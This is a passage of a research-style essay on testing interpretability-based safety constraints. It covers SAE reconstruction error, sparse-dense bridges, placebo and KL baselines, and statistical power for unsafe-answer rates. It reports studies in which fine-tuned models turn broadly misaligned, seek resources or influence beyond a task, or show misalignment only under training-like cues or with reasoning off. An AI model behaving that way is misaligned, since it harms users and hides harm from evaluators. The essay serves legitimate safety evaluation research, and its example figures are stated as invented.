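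Drori set discarded nodes to zero and acknowledges that OpenAI's method, which sets them to their average activation, may give more faithful circuits. Gao and colleagues concede that using the average is not the strictest test either. If a node doesn't matter, it should be replaceable with any value it normally takes, and in early tests this standard was much harder for their circuits to meet. A commenter on Drori's post recommends switching off random or adversarially chosen subsets of the discarded nodes, since a pruning method can otherwise discard a set of nodes whose effects happen to cancel out.

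Even a faithful account of a sparse model may not apply to a dense one. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed single weights, had a language model describe the text on which each removal mattered, and tested the descriptions on new text. The descriptions held up reliably for 9.6 percent of the nonzero weights in a sparse model and 1.5 percent in a dense model of the same design, down from 21.4 and 13.2 percent on the text used to write them. Explanations of individual weights in a sparse model therefore have few counterparts in a dense one. If anything carries over, it is more likely to be the model's general method for solving a task.

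Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two kinds of model directly with what they call bridges. They train a sparse model next to a finished dense one. Before each attention or feed-forward step $i$, an encoder $f_i$ turns the dense activations $\mathbf h_i^{d}$ into sparse ones, and a decoder $g_i$ turns the sparse activations $\mathbf h_i^{s}$ into dense ones. One part of the loss penalizes errors in these translations. Another runs the input through one model up to step $i$, crosses the bridge and finishes in the other model:

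$$\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(y^{d},\,S_i(f_i(\mathbf h_i^{d}))\big)+\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(y^{d},\,D_i(g_i(\mathbf h_i^{s}))\big).$$

Here $y^d$ is the dense model's normal output, and $S_i$ and $D_i$ are the remaining steps of the sparse and dense models. Eight steps allow 256 mixtures of the two models, but the loss covers only those that switch once.

In one test, the models received a string that opened with a double quotation mark. Changing the sparse model's quote-type channel to "single" and carrying that change across the bridge made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar change, testing whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

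These results suggest that the dense model uses the information the sparse channel represents, but they don't show that it computes that information the way the sparse model does. Each bridge works like an SAE whose features are the sparse model's activations, as the team points out, so it could find a useful direction even if the two models' circuits were quite different.

### What an SAE's reconstruction leaves out

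An SAE reconstructs activations $\mathbf x$ as $\hat{\mathbf x}$, leaving an error $\mathbf e=\mathbf x-\hat{\mathbf x}$. If a researcher replaces $\mathbf x$ with $\hat{\mathbf x}$ in the model, the later layers don't receive the information in $\mathbf e$. A behaviour that depends on this information may disappear, even though the original model still has that behaviour.

The usual measure of the damage is the share of loss recovered. Let $L$ be the average prediction loss of the original model, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ the loss with the reconstruction in place, and $L_0$ the loss when all the activations at that point are zero. Then

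$$R=\frac{L_0-L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_0-L}.$$

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) gets a loss-recovered score of 100 percent if it reconstructs a layer's activations perfectly, and 0 if its reconstruction is no better than replacing them with zeros. A high score is easy to get because zeroing a whole layer's activations ruins most models. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (Kissane et al., 2024) reports an SAE that scored 95.07 percent but raised the model's loss by 0.502 nats (units based on the natural logarithm). That increase divided the probability the model gave the correct next word fragment by about 1.65, as a geometric average.

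The increase in loss is easier to interpret than the percentage, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports it for nine models. SAE reconstruction raised the loss of Pythia-6.9B from 2.97 to 3.20 nats, slightly above the 3.19 of an unaltered Pythia-1.4B. By this measure, a researcher studying Pythia-6.9B through that SAE would be studying a model slightly weaker than one about a fifth of its size. The loss of the other eight models rose by 0.08 to 0.18 nats.

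Even a small average increase can hide the loss of a rare behaviour. Suppose the original loss is 3 nats, zeroing raises it to 11, and the SAE's reconstruction raises it to 3.16, so $R$ is 98 percent. Suppose also that one prediction in 10,000 is the first word of a refusal. The original model gives that word a probability of 0.95, but the reconstruction lowers it to 0.05, so the model goes from nearly always refusing to almost never refusing. The loss on these predictions rises by 2.94 nats, which adds only about 0.0003 to the average and lowers $R$ from 98.000 to 97.996 percent.

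The refusal rate is a much better measure than loss recovered, even when loss recovered is computed on refusals alone. If zeroing gives a loss of 11 nats on refusals too, the score is $(11-3.00)/(11-0.05)$, or 73 percent, which looks like a partial success even though the refusals are almost gone.

Kissane and colleagues found a real case of this kind in Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, a very small model. They trained one SAE on web text and another on chat conversations, with the same settings. On chat text, the web SAE recovered 95.07 percent of the loss and the chat SAE recovered 96.18 percent. They also tested how well each could rebuild the refusal direction, which is the average difference between the model's activations for harmful and harmless requests. One feature from the chat SAE rebuilt it better than 32 features from the web SAE. On web text, where harmful requests are rare, the web SAE recovered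 97.11 percent of the loss, so the problem did not show in its standard score. The result fits the finding by Korznikov and colleagues that SAEs tend to miss rare features.

A simplified model can also match the original on familiar data but differ from it on new data. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small models to match brackets and then simplified one attention layer. When that layer used only four dimensions to compute where to attend, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model's predictions often differed from it.

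Another simplification had the opposite effect. Forcing each position to attend to a single earlier one made the model slightly better than the original at handling nesting deeper than any in its training data. This constraint probably acted as a regularizer that happened to suit the task. A researcher who tested only the simplified model would have overestimated the original's performance, so a good safety result in a simplified model isn't a cautious estimate of the original's behavior.

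### Testing the ordinary model

The most basic check is to measure the behaviour in both models with the same prompts, including rare and unfamiliar ones. If the models are separate networks, some difference is normal, since two ordinary networks trained from different random starts also differ. Gao and colleagues found that their sparse and dense models had trouble with much the same word fragments, and the correlation was about as high as between two dense models. A safety researcher needs the same comparison for the behaviour in question, because agreement on typical code is weak evidence of agreement on refusals or deception.

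For an SAE, the next step is to restore the error. Adding back all of $\mathbf e$ gives $\hat{\mathbf x}+\mathbf e=\mathbf x$, so the behaviour must return. Finding which part of the error brings it back is more informative. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) splits the error into a part that is linearly predictable from the activations and a remainder, and finds that both contribute to the rise in loss, roughly in proportion to their size. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, restoring a single component cut the rise in loss by 44 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 11 percent in the other eight models. Both tests measured average loss, but a researcher could measure refusal rates instead.

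This check also needs a placebo. Suppose the original model refuses 95 percent of harmful requests and the model with the reconstruction refuses 5 percent. To test whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect, we can add a random vector of the same length as $\mathbf e$ to the original activations. If the model still refuses 93 percent of requests, the SAE has dropped something that refusals depend on. If it refuses only 10 percent, refusals are fragile at that layer, and we learn little about what the SAE dropped.

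The researcher should also keep $\mathbf e$ in place when changing SAE features, so that nothing else about the model changes. If the model still refuses after the researcher switches off every feature linked to refusal, the information it uses to refuse may be in $\mathbf e$, in features that nobody linked to refusal, or in other parts of the model.

Good reconstruction doesn't remove the need for such tests. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compares six SAEs at one point in a small Gemma model. For three simple behaviours, reconstruction error had almost no correlation (between −0.11 and 0.03) with the error in predicting features' combined effect from their separate effects.

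The strongest check is to intervene in the ordinary model, with no SAE or sparse model in place. Kissane and colleagues did this with the refusal feature from their chat SAE. If $\mathbf d$ is the feature's direction, scaled to length one, they replaced every activation vector $\mathbf c$ in the original model with

$$\mathbf c-(\mathbf c^\top\mathbf d)\,\mathbf d.$$

On 100 harmful requests, this intervention suppressed refusals slightly more than removing the refusal direction, and more than removing the closest feature from the web SAE. The SAE was used only to find the direction, so its reconstruction error can't explain the result. The only check for damage to the model's general abilities was reading some of its answers.

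A researcher without a matching direction in the ordinary model can still test whether that model behaves as the constrained model's circuit predicts. Gao and colleagues found that their sparse model computes how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. A long list should therefore dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. This happened in both the full sparse model and dense models of similar capability. Since nobody had trained either kind of model to make this error, it is good evidence that something carried over to the dense models. But any method that averages over the text would probably fail on long lists, so the result supports averaging in general more than this particular circuit.

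Arora and colleagues trace circuits through the ordinary model's neurons, so their findings don't have to transfer from one model to another. Those circuits still leave out most of the network, so they need the same tests on new inputs that exposed the errors in Drori's circuits.

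## Running the full comparison on a safety result

Most safety studies discussed so far ran only one or two of the comparisons that distinguish between the rival explanations. The full procedure has six steps, and their order matters because each step fixes a choice that a researcher could otherwise change after seeing the results.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a chat model on customer-service conversations. The interpretable constraint removes the part of every update that lies along 100 SAE features linked to harmful requests. The placebo does the same with 100 random features, and a KL penalty serves as the matched regularizer. A judge then scores each version's answers to the same 500 harmful prompts.

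| Condition (invented numbers) | Unsafe answers out of 500 | Unsafe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 120 | 24 |
| Interpretable constraint | 40 | 8 |
| Placebo constraint | 55 | 11 |
| KL penalty | 50 | 10 |

### Step 1: write down the claim

The researcher first writes down which claim the experiment tests. In the example, a claim about safety alone requires only comparing 8 percent with 24 percent. A claim about readability also requires the KL penalty result of 10 percent, and a claim about these particular features requires the placebo result of 11 percent. This plan should also name the main safety test and the smallest difference that would matter. Writing it takes almost no effort and keeps the researcher from choosing a claim afterward to fit the results.

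A plan can still mislead if it relies on a pilot study that overstated an effect by chance. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured how fine-tuning on harmful medical advice changes a model's other behaviour. Kaplan tested seven kinds of behaviour in a preliminary run and kept the two that had shifted most. On one of them, seeking resources or influence that a task doesn't need, the share of acceptable answers had dropped by about 18 points. Kaplan wrote new questions for the main experiment, where the drop was 12 points. Some shrinkage is normal when a researcher picks a test because it showed a large effect, so the final test needs new questions.

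The plan should also specify the reference model. When the fine-tuning data are harmful, a good reference is the same model fine-tuned on a harmless version of the data, as in Kaplan's experiments. Comparing with the original model would mix the effect of the harmful content with the effect of fine-tuning itself.

### Step 2: record what each model learned

For every run, the researcher records the training loss, the size of the update and the performance on clean data, which consists of new, harmless customer questions. These measurements can rule out the possibility that the constrained model is safer only because it barely learned its task.

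Lowering the learning rate can produce such a safety gain on its own. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) found that harmfulness after fine-tuning rose with the learning rate and then levelled off, and suggests a lower rate as a simple remedy. But in *DataRx* (2026), models fine-tuned at a higher rate generally did better on their tasks. Without a task score, readers therefore can't tell whether a good safety score reflects an effective safeguard or a learning rate too low for the model to learn its task well.

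Recording the loss and the update size takes almost no extra work, and the clean test requires some extra answers. The most likely mistake is comparing total losses. A KL penalty adds its own term to the loss, so the researcher has to compare only the task loss.

### Step 3: vary the strength of every constraint

A comparison at a single strength can favour either side, as the experiments with random words in place of image descriptions showed. The researcher therefore runs the constraint, the placebo and the KL penalty at several strengths each, and plots unsafe answers against clean performance. This rules out an advantage that comes only from one method having a better setting.

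Testing three methods at five strengths each takes 15 training runs. Early stopping needs fewer, because the saved checkpoints of a single run provide a range of strengths. It can also be a strong baseline. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, with two random seeds each. In the seven runs that produced emergent misalignment, the model had learned an average of 93 percent of the task by the last checkpoint before the misalignment appeared. For GPT-4o, where they had no access to checkpoints, cutting the learning rate to 3 percent of its usual value removed 76.5 percent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 percent of the task performance. An interpretability constraint against emergent misalignment should have to outperform both early stopping and a lower learning rate.

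Schreiber and Goldstein counted a checkpoint as safe if it was not significantly worse than a model trained on secure code. A small or noisy test can miss real harm, so some of those checkpoints may already have been slightly misaligned.

### Step 4: tune the placebo and the regularizer equally

Equal tuning gives every method the same number of trials, the same validation data and the same rule for choosing a winner, but not necessarily the same settings. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) compared plain LoRA with nine newer variants. The best learning rate could differ tenfold between methods, but when each method used its own best rate, peak task performance differed by only 1 to 2 percent. Of 64 earlier papers Lee and colleagues checked, 46 had used a fixed learning rate. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* likewise concludes from more than 3,000 experiments that well-tuned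 LoRA matches or beats most of its variants. Both studies measured task performance, so tuning might matter more or less for safety.

Lee and colleagues also give a reason why the best learning rates differ. The best rate tends to be lower where the loss surface is more sharply curved, and some LoRA starting points are in such regions. A starting point built from SAE features could have the same effect, so plain LoRA and a random starting point each need their own learning-rate search.

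Unequal tuning also gives one method more chances at a lucky result. With 500 prompts and a true rate of 10 percent, the measured rate typically varies by about 1.3 points by chance. If an experimenter tries five equally good constraint strengths and reports the best result, the reported rate will be about 1.6 points too low on average, assuming independent errors. If the KL penalty is tried at only one strength, this luck could account for most of the constraint's 2-point lead. Choosing settings on validation prompts and reporting results on different ones removes the problem.

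Equal tuning takes the most compute of any step, because testing three learning rates at five strengths for three methods requires 45 runs. Kaczér and colleagues describe the KL penalty's own training overhead as negligible.

Matching on training loss, update size or KL distance can also mislead, because these are all results of training and the constraint can change them. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) warns against comparing treated and untreated cases that have the same value of something the treatment affects. For example, if a treatment saves weak patients who would otherwise have died, its survivors will be weaker on average than untreated survivors.

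The same can happen with training runs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all random seeds learn quickly and end with 12 percent unsafe answers, while the other half learn slowly and end with 8 percent. Suppose also that the constraint raises the training loss but has no effect on safety:

| Method | Loss, fast seeds | Loss, slow seeds | Average unsafe answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
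| KL penalty | 0.7 | 0.9 | 10 |
| Constraint | 0.9 | 1.1 | 10 |

A researcher who compares only runs with a loss of 0.9 will compare fast constrained runs, at 12 percent, with slow KL runs, at 8 percent. The constraint will look 4 points worse, although it made no difference.

Researchers can avoid this problem by matching settings instead of individual runs. They use pilot runs to find the KL weight that gives the same average loss as the constraint, fix that weight before scoring safety, and then keep every run. This only shows whether the constraint scores better on safety than a KL penalty that fits the training data equally well. It doesn't measure how much of the constraint's effect comes from limiting what the model learns.

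### Step 5: test selectivity where harm could hide

The researcher next checks whether the safeguard blocks only harmful learning. This takes several safety tests and several benign tasks, because the ranking of persona vectors and KL penalties reversed from one benign task to another. Adding a safety test only requires more answers from the trained models, but each benign task needs its own training runs.

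Standard safety prompts can miss what a model has learned. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent ordinary helpful conversation. On general questions, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembled the insecure code, the rate was 22.3 percent. Some of the tests should therefore contain cues from the fine-tuning data, such as harmful requests written as customer-service tickets if the model was fine-tuned on such tickets.

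Reasoning can also hide the effect of fine-tuning. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice that was 75 percent harmful. The model's rate of acceptable answers about self-interest was 1.2 points below that of a model trained on correct advice when it reasoned before answering, and 30.4 points below with reasoning switched off. A researcher who tested a safeguard only with reasoning on could wrongly conclude that the safeguard had prevented the model from learning from the harmful advice.

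Running more tests also produces more false alarms. With ten independent tests at the usual 5 percent threshold, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one will show a difference where none exists. An overall average can hide real changes. Kaplan's average over seven kinds of behaviour stayed the same even though some of them had changed. The plan in step 1 therefore names one main test.

### Step 6: repeat over prompts and training runs

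The constraint's 3-point lead over the placebo may be chance. The standard error, which measures how much chance typically moves the difference, is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{0.08\times0.92+0.11\times0.89}{500}}\approx 0.0185,$$

or 1.85 points. The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about −0.6 to 6.6 points. The features might therefore do nothing, or they might prevent more than a third of the unsafe answers that plain fine-tuning adds to the constraint's 8 percent. The 16-point gain over plain fine-tuning is much more certain, with an interval from 11.6 to 20.4.

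An experiment's power is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. With 500 prompts per condition, the power to detect a true 3-point difference is only about 37 percent. The number needed for 80 percent power is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.08\times0.92+0.11\times0.89)}{0.03^2}\approx 1{,}500$$

prompts per condition. Detecting the 2-point lead over the KL penalty would take about 3,200.

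These calculations treat the two sets of answers as independent, but both models answered the same prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing models prompt by prompt, which removes the noise that comes from some prompts being harder than others. If 26 prompts produced unsafe answers from both models, 29 from the placebo model only and 14 from the constrained model only, the interval would run from 0.4 to 5.6 points, and about 740 prompts would be enough for 80 percent power. A researcher who keeps the score for each prompt can therefore get a more precise estimate from the same data.

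Related prompts, by contrast, widen the interval. If the 500 prompts were 100 requests in five wordings each, the answers to the five wordings of a request would tend to agree. With a correlation of 0.5 between those answers, the unpaired interval would widen to between −3.3 and 9.3 points. Miller found that ignoring such groups can make a standard error three times too small.

A model can also answer the same prompt differently each time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that for about 7.5 percent of prompts, the label from a single answer differed from the majority label of 20 answers. This matters most for identifying which requests a constraint fixed. Using a single answer per prompt adds noise to the average rate but doesn't bias it. Scoring the unchanged model twice is an easy way to see how large the noise is. In Kaplan's tests, which used 180 questions, two such scores typically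 differed by about 3 points.

Testing on more prompts can't remove the variation between training runs. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated each fine-tuning run with five random seeds. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73 percent of harmful requests with one seed and 82 percent with another, on the same data and settings. Schreiber and Goldstein found significant emergent misalignment on both seeds in only two of 12 models, and on just one seed in three others. Kaplan, by contrast, found that repeated runs agreed within their margins of error. Because the amount of variation differs between experiments, each experiment has to measure its own.

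Suppose the unsafe rate in the example has a standard deviation of 2 points between seeds. With one training run per method, the interval for the 3-point lead widens to between −3.6 and 9.6 points. Tripling the prompts to 1,500 narrows it only to between −2.9 and 8.9. Even with unlimited prompts, detecting the lead with 80 percent power would take at least seven runs of each method. The figure of 1,500 prompts therefore applies only to comparing two particular trained models, and a claim about the methods also requires repeated training runs.

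### Showing that a placebo works as well

To show that the constraint and the placebo work equally well, a researcher has to rule out every difference large enough to matter. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the standard method. The researcher chooses a margin in advance and concludes that the two methods are equivalent if the 90 percent confidence interval for their difference lies inside it. A 90 percent interval is enough because the method tests each side of the margin separately at the 5 percent level.

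The margin should come from the explanation under test. In *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) give the example of a drug that halves a muscle's force. If acid in the muscle were the cause, the muscle's pH should change by about 0.3, so they set a margin of 0.1. If the measured change were reliably smaller than that, acid couldn't be a sufficient explanation.

In the safety example, a researcher might attribute the gain to the features only if they account for at least a quarter of its 16 points, a margin of 4 points. The 90 percent interval for the constraint's lead over the placebo runs from about 0 to 6 points, so the experiment shows neither a difference nor equivalence. If the two methods were equal, about 920 prompts per condition would give an 80 percent chance of showing equivalence within that margin.

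A margin of 8 points, half the gain, would be wide enough to conclude that the features account for less than half of the improvement for these two models. But if seeds vary by 2 points, the interval for the methods extends to 8.6, which is beyond the margin, so the conclusion no longer holds for the methods.

### Random constraints as null models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability methods need a more general version of the placebo, since many of them find plausible explanations in networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis of the time found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions, because the researchers deliberately did not correct for the thousands of tests involved.

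The check compares a finding with those from null models, which keep the network's design but destroy the mechanism that the finding is supposed to describe. The researcher chooses a score $T$, such as a probe's accuracy, and applies the same method to the real network and to $B$ null models. The p-value is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b: T_b\ge T_{\text{real}}\}}{B+1},$$

where $T_b$ is the score of null model $b$ and $\#$ counts the null models that do at least as well as the real one. With 20 null models, the real network has to beat all of them to reach 0.048. With 100, the smallest possible value is 0.0099.

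The choice of null can reverse a conclusion. In one of the paper's experiments, linear probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, detected the sentiment of film reviews far better than guessing. But no layer did significantly better than 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Random layers still pass on the words of a review, and those alone reveal much of its sentiment. When the probes identified parts of speech instead, the middle layers did beat the random copies.

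For a safety constraint, each null model is a new placebo with its own random features and training seed, and $T$ is the reduction in unsafe answers. If two of 20 placebos left at most 8 percent of answers unsafe, the p-value would be 3/21, or 0.14. The test is valid only if the researcher treats the real constraint exactly like the placebos, including in tuning. It also takes more compute here than in most interpretability work, because each null model needs a full fine-tuning run, while elsewhere it may need only one pass through the network.

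Other nulls answer other questions. Random features test whether any subspace of that size would do. Features that are active on ordinary text test whether the constraint merely protects directions that the model uses a lot. The paper also suggests random rotations, and in this example algebra gives the answer without an experiment. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions of length one that span the 100 features, the constraint removes $UU^\top\Delta$ from each update $\Delta$. Rotating the directions among themselves replaces $U$ with $UR$, and

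$$(UR)(UR)^\top=U\,RR^\top U^\top=UU^\top.$$

Rotating the directions within the blocked subspace leaves the constrained model exactly the same, although the rotated directions may be unreadable. Readable features can help the researcher choose which subspace to block, but the readability of each direction adds nothing to the safety gain.

A constraint can fail to beat the nulls even when its features matter, because a result can have two causes that are each sufficient. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a small circuit that copies its input to two nodes, $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. Removing either node alone doesn't change the output, although both carry the signal. Similarly, a very strong constraint might preserve refusals whatever directions it blocks, even if blocking the right features would have preserved them at a much lower strength.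 The sweep in step 3 can reveal this. If a weak version of the constraint left 12 percent unsafe and an equally weak placebo left 20 percent, the features would matter even though the strong versions were nearly tied.

### What each pattern of results permits

In this table, "better" means that the 95 percent interval excludes zero, and "equivalent" means that the 90 percent interval lies inside the margin. Both intervals account for variation between training runs.

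| Result for the interpretable constraint | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| Equivalent to plain fine-tuning | There is no safety gain to explain. |
| Better than plain fine-tuning, equivalent to both the placebo and the matched regularizer | Limiting learning is enough to explain the gain. If the report credits interpretability, the constraint is a hidden regularizer. |
| Better than the placebo, equivalent to the matched regularizer | The content matters within this design, but an ordinary penalty does as well without it. |
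| Better than the matched regularizer, equivalent to the placebo | Something about the constraint's form helps, such as the layer where it acts. Its content does not. |
| Better than both, and useful learning remains intact | Regularization works through the right features, which determine what the model doesn't learn. |
| Better than both, but equivalent to a constraint built from the same safety data without interpreting features | Information about safety matters. Interpreting features adds nothing measurable. |
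| Better than both, but with less useful learning | The constraint may simply be stronger. Compare again at equal clean performance. |
| Better on standard prompts only, not on prompts with training cues or with reasoning off | The constraint hides some of the harmful learning. |
| Neither better than nor equivalent to the placebo | The role of the content is undecided. |

The invented example belongs in the last row. Its gain over plain fine-tuning is real for the models tested, but the data don't show whether the 100 features were worth finding.

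### When the cause can stay unknown

A developer who only needs a safer product can accept the example's result without knowing its cause, as long as the tests cover the exact model that customers will use and prompts like theirs, and the harm is common enough to measure. An unexplained gain may not hold when the model or the data changes, so the developer has to repeat the safety tests after every change. The KL penalty may be the better choice here because its results are statistically indistinguishable from the constraint's and it needs no SAE.

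A safety argument often has to cover more than the tests did. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much evidence a test provides when it finds no harmful answers. Suppose a model's rate of harmful answers is either $p$ or $p/2$. After 520 clean answers, the odds in favour of the lower rate rise by a factor of about 14 if $p$ is 1 percent, but only 1.3 if $p$ is 0.1 percent. If $p is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean answers can't double the odds. The calculation assumes a fixed set of prompts. Skilled attackers who usually succeed against unsafe models and usually fail against safe ones can provide much more evidence per attempt.

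For rare harms, a safety argument may therefore rely on a mechanism, for example that the model can't deceive users because training blocked the features for deception. Such an argument depends on why the constraint worked. If the constraint is a general limit on learning, it may make deception less common in tests without removing the model's ability to deceive in a situation that nobody tested. Only a result from the row of the table where regularization works through the right features can support this argument, and only for the kinds of harmful learning that the experiment covered.

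Readable features are evidence of safety only if they distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. Suppose auditors find a clear refusal feature in 90 percent of models that refuse reliably and in 85 percent of models that don't. Finding one would raise the odds that a model refuses reliably by a factor of only about 1.06. Placebo-trained models are useful for measuring the second rate because they went through the same training without the meaningful features.
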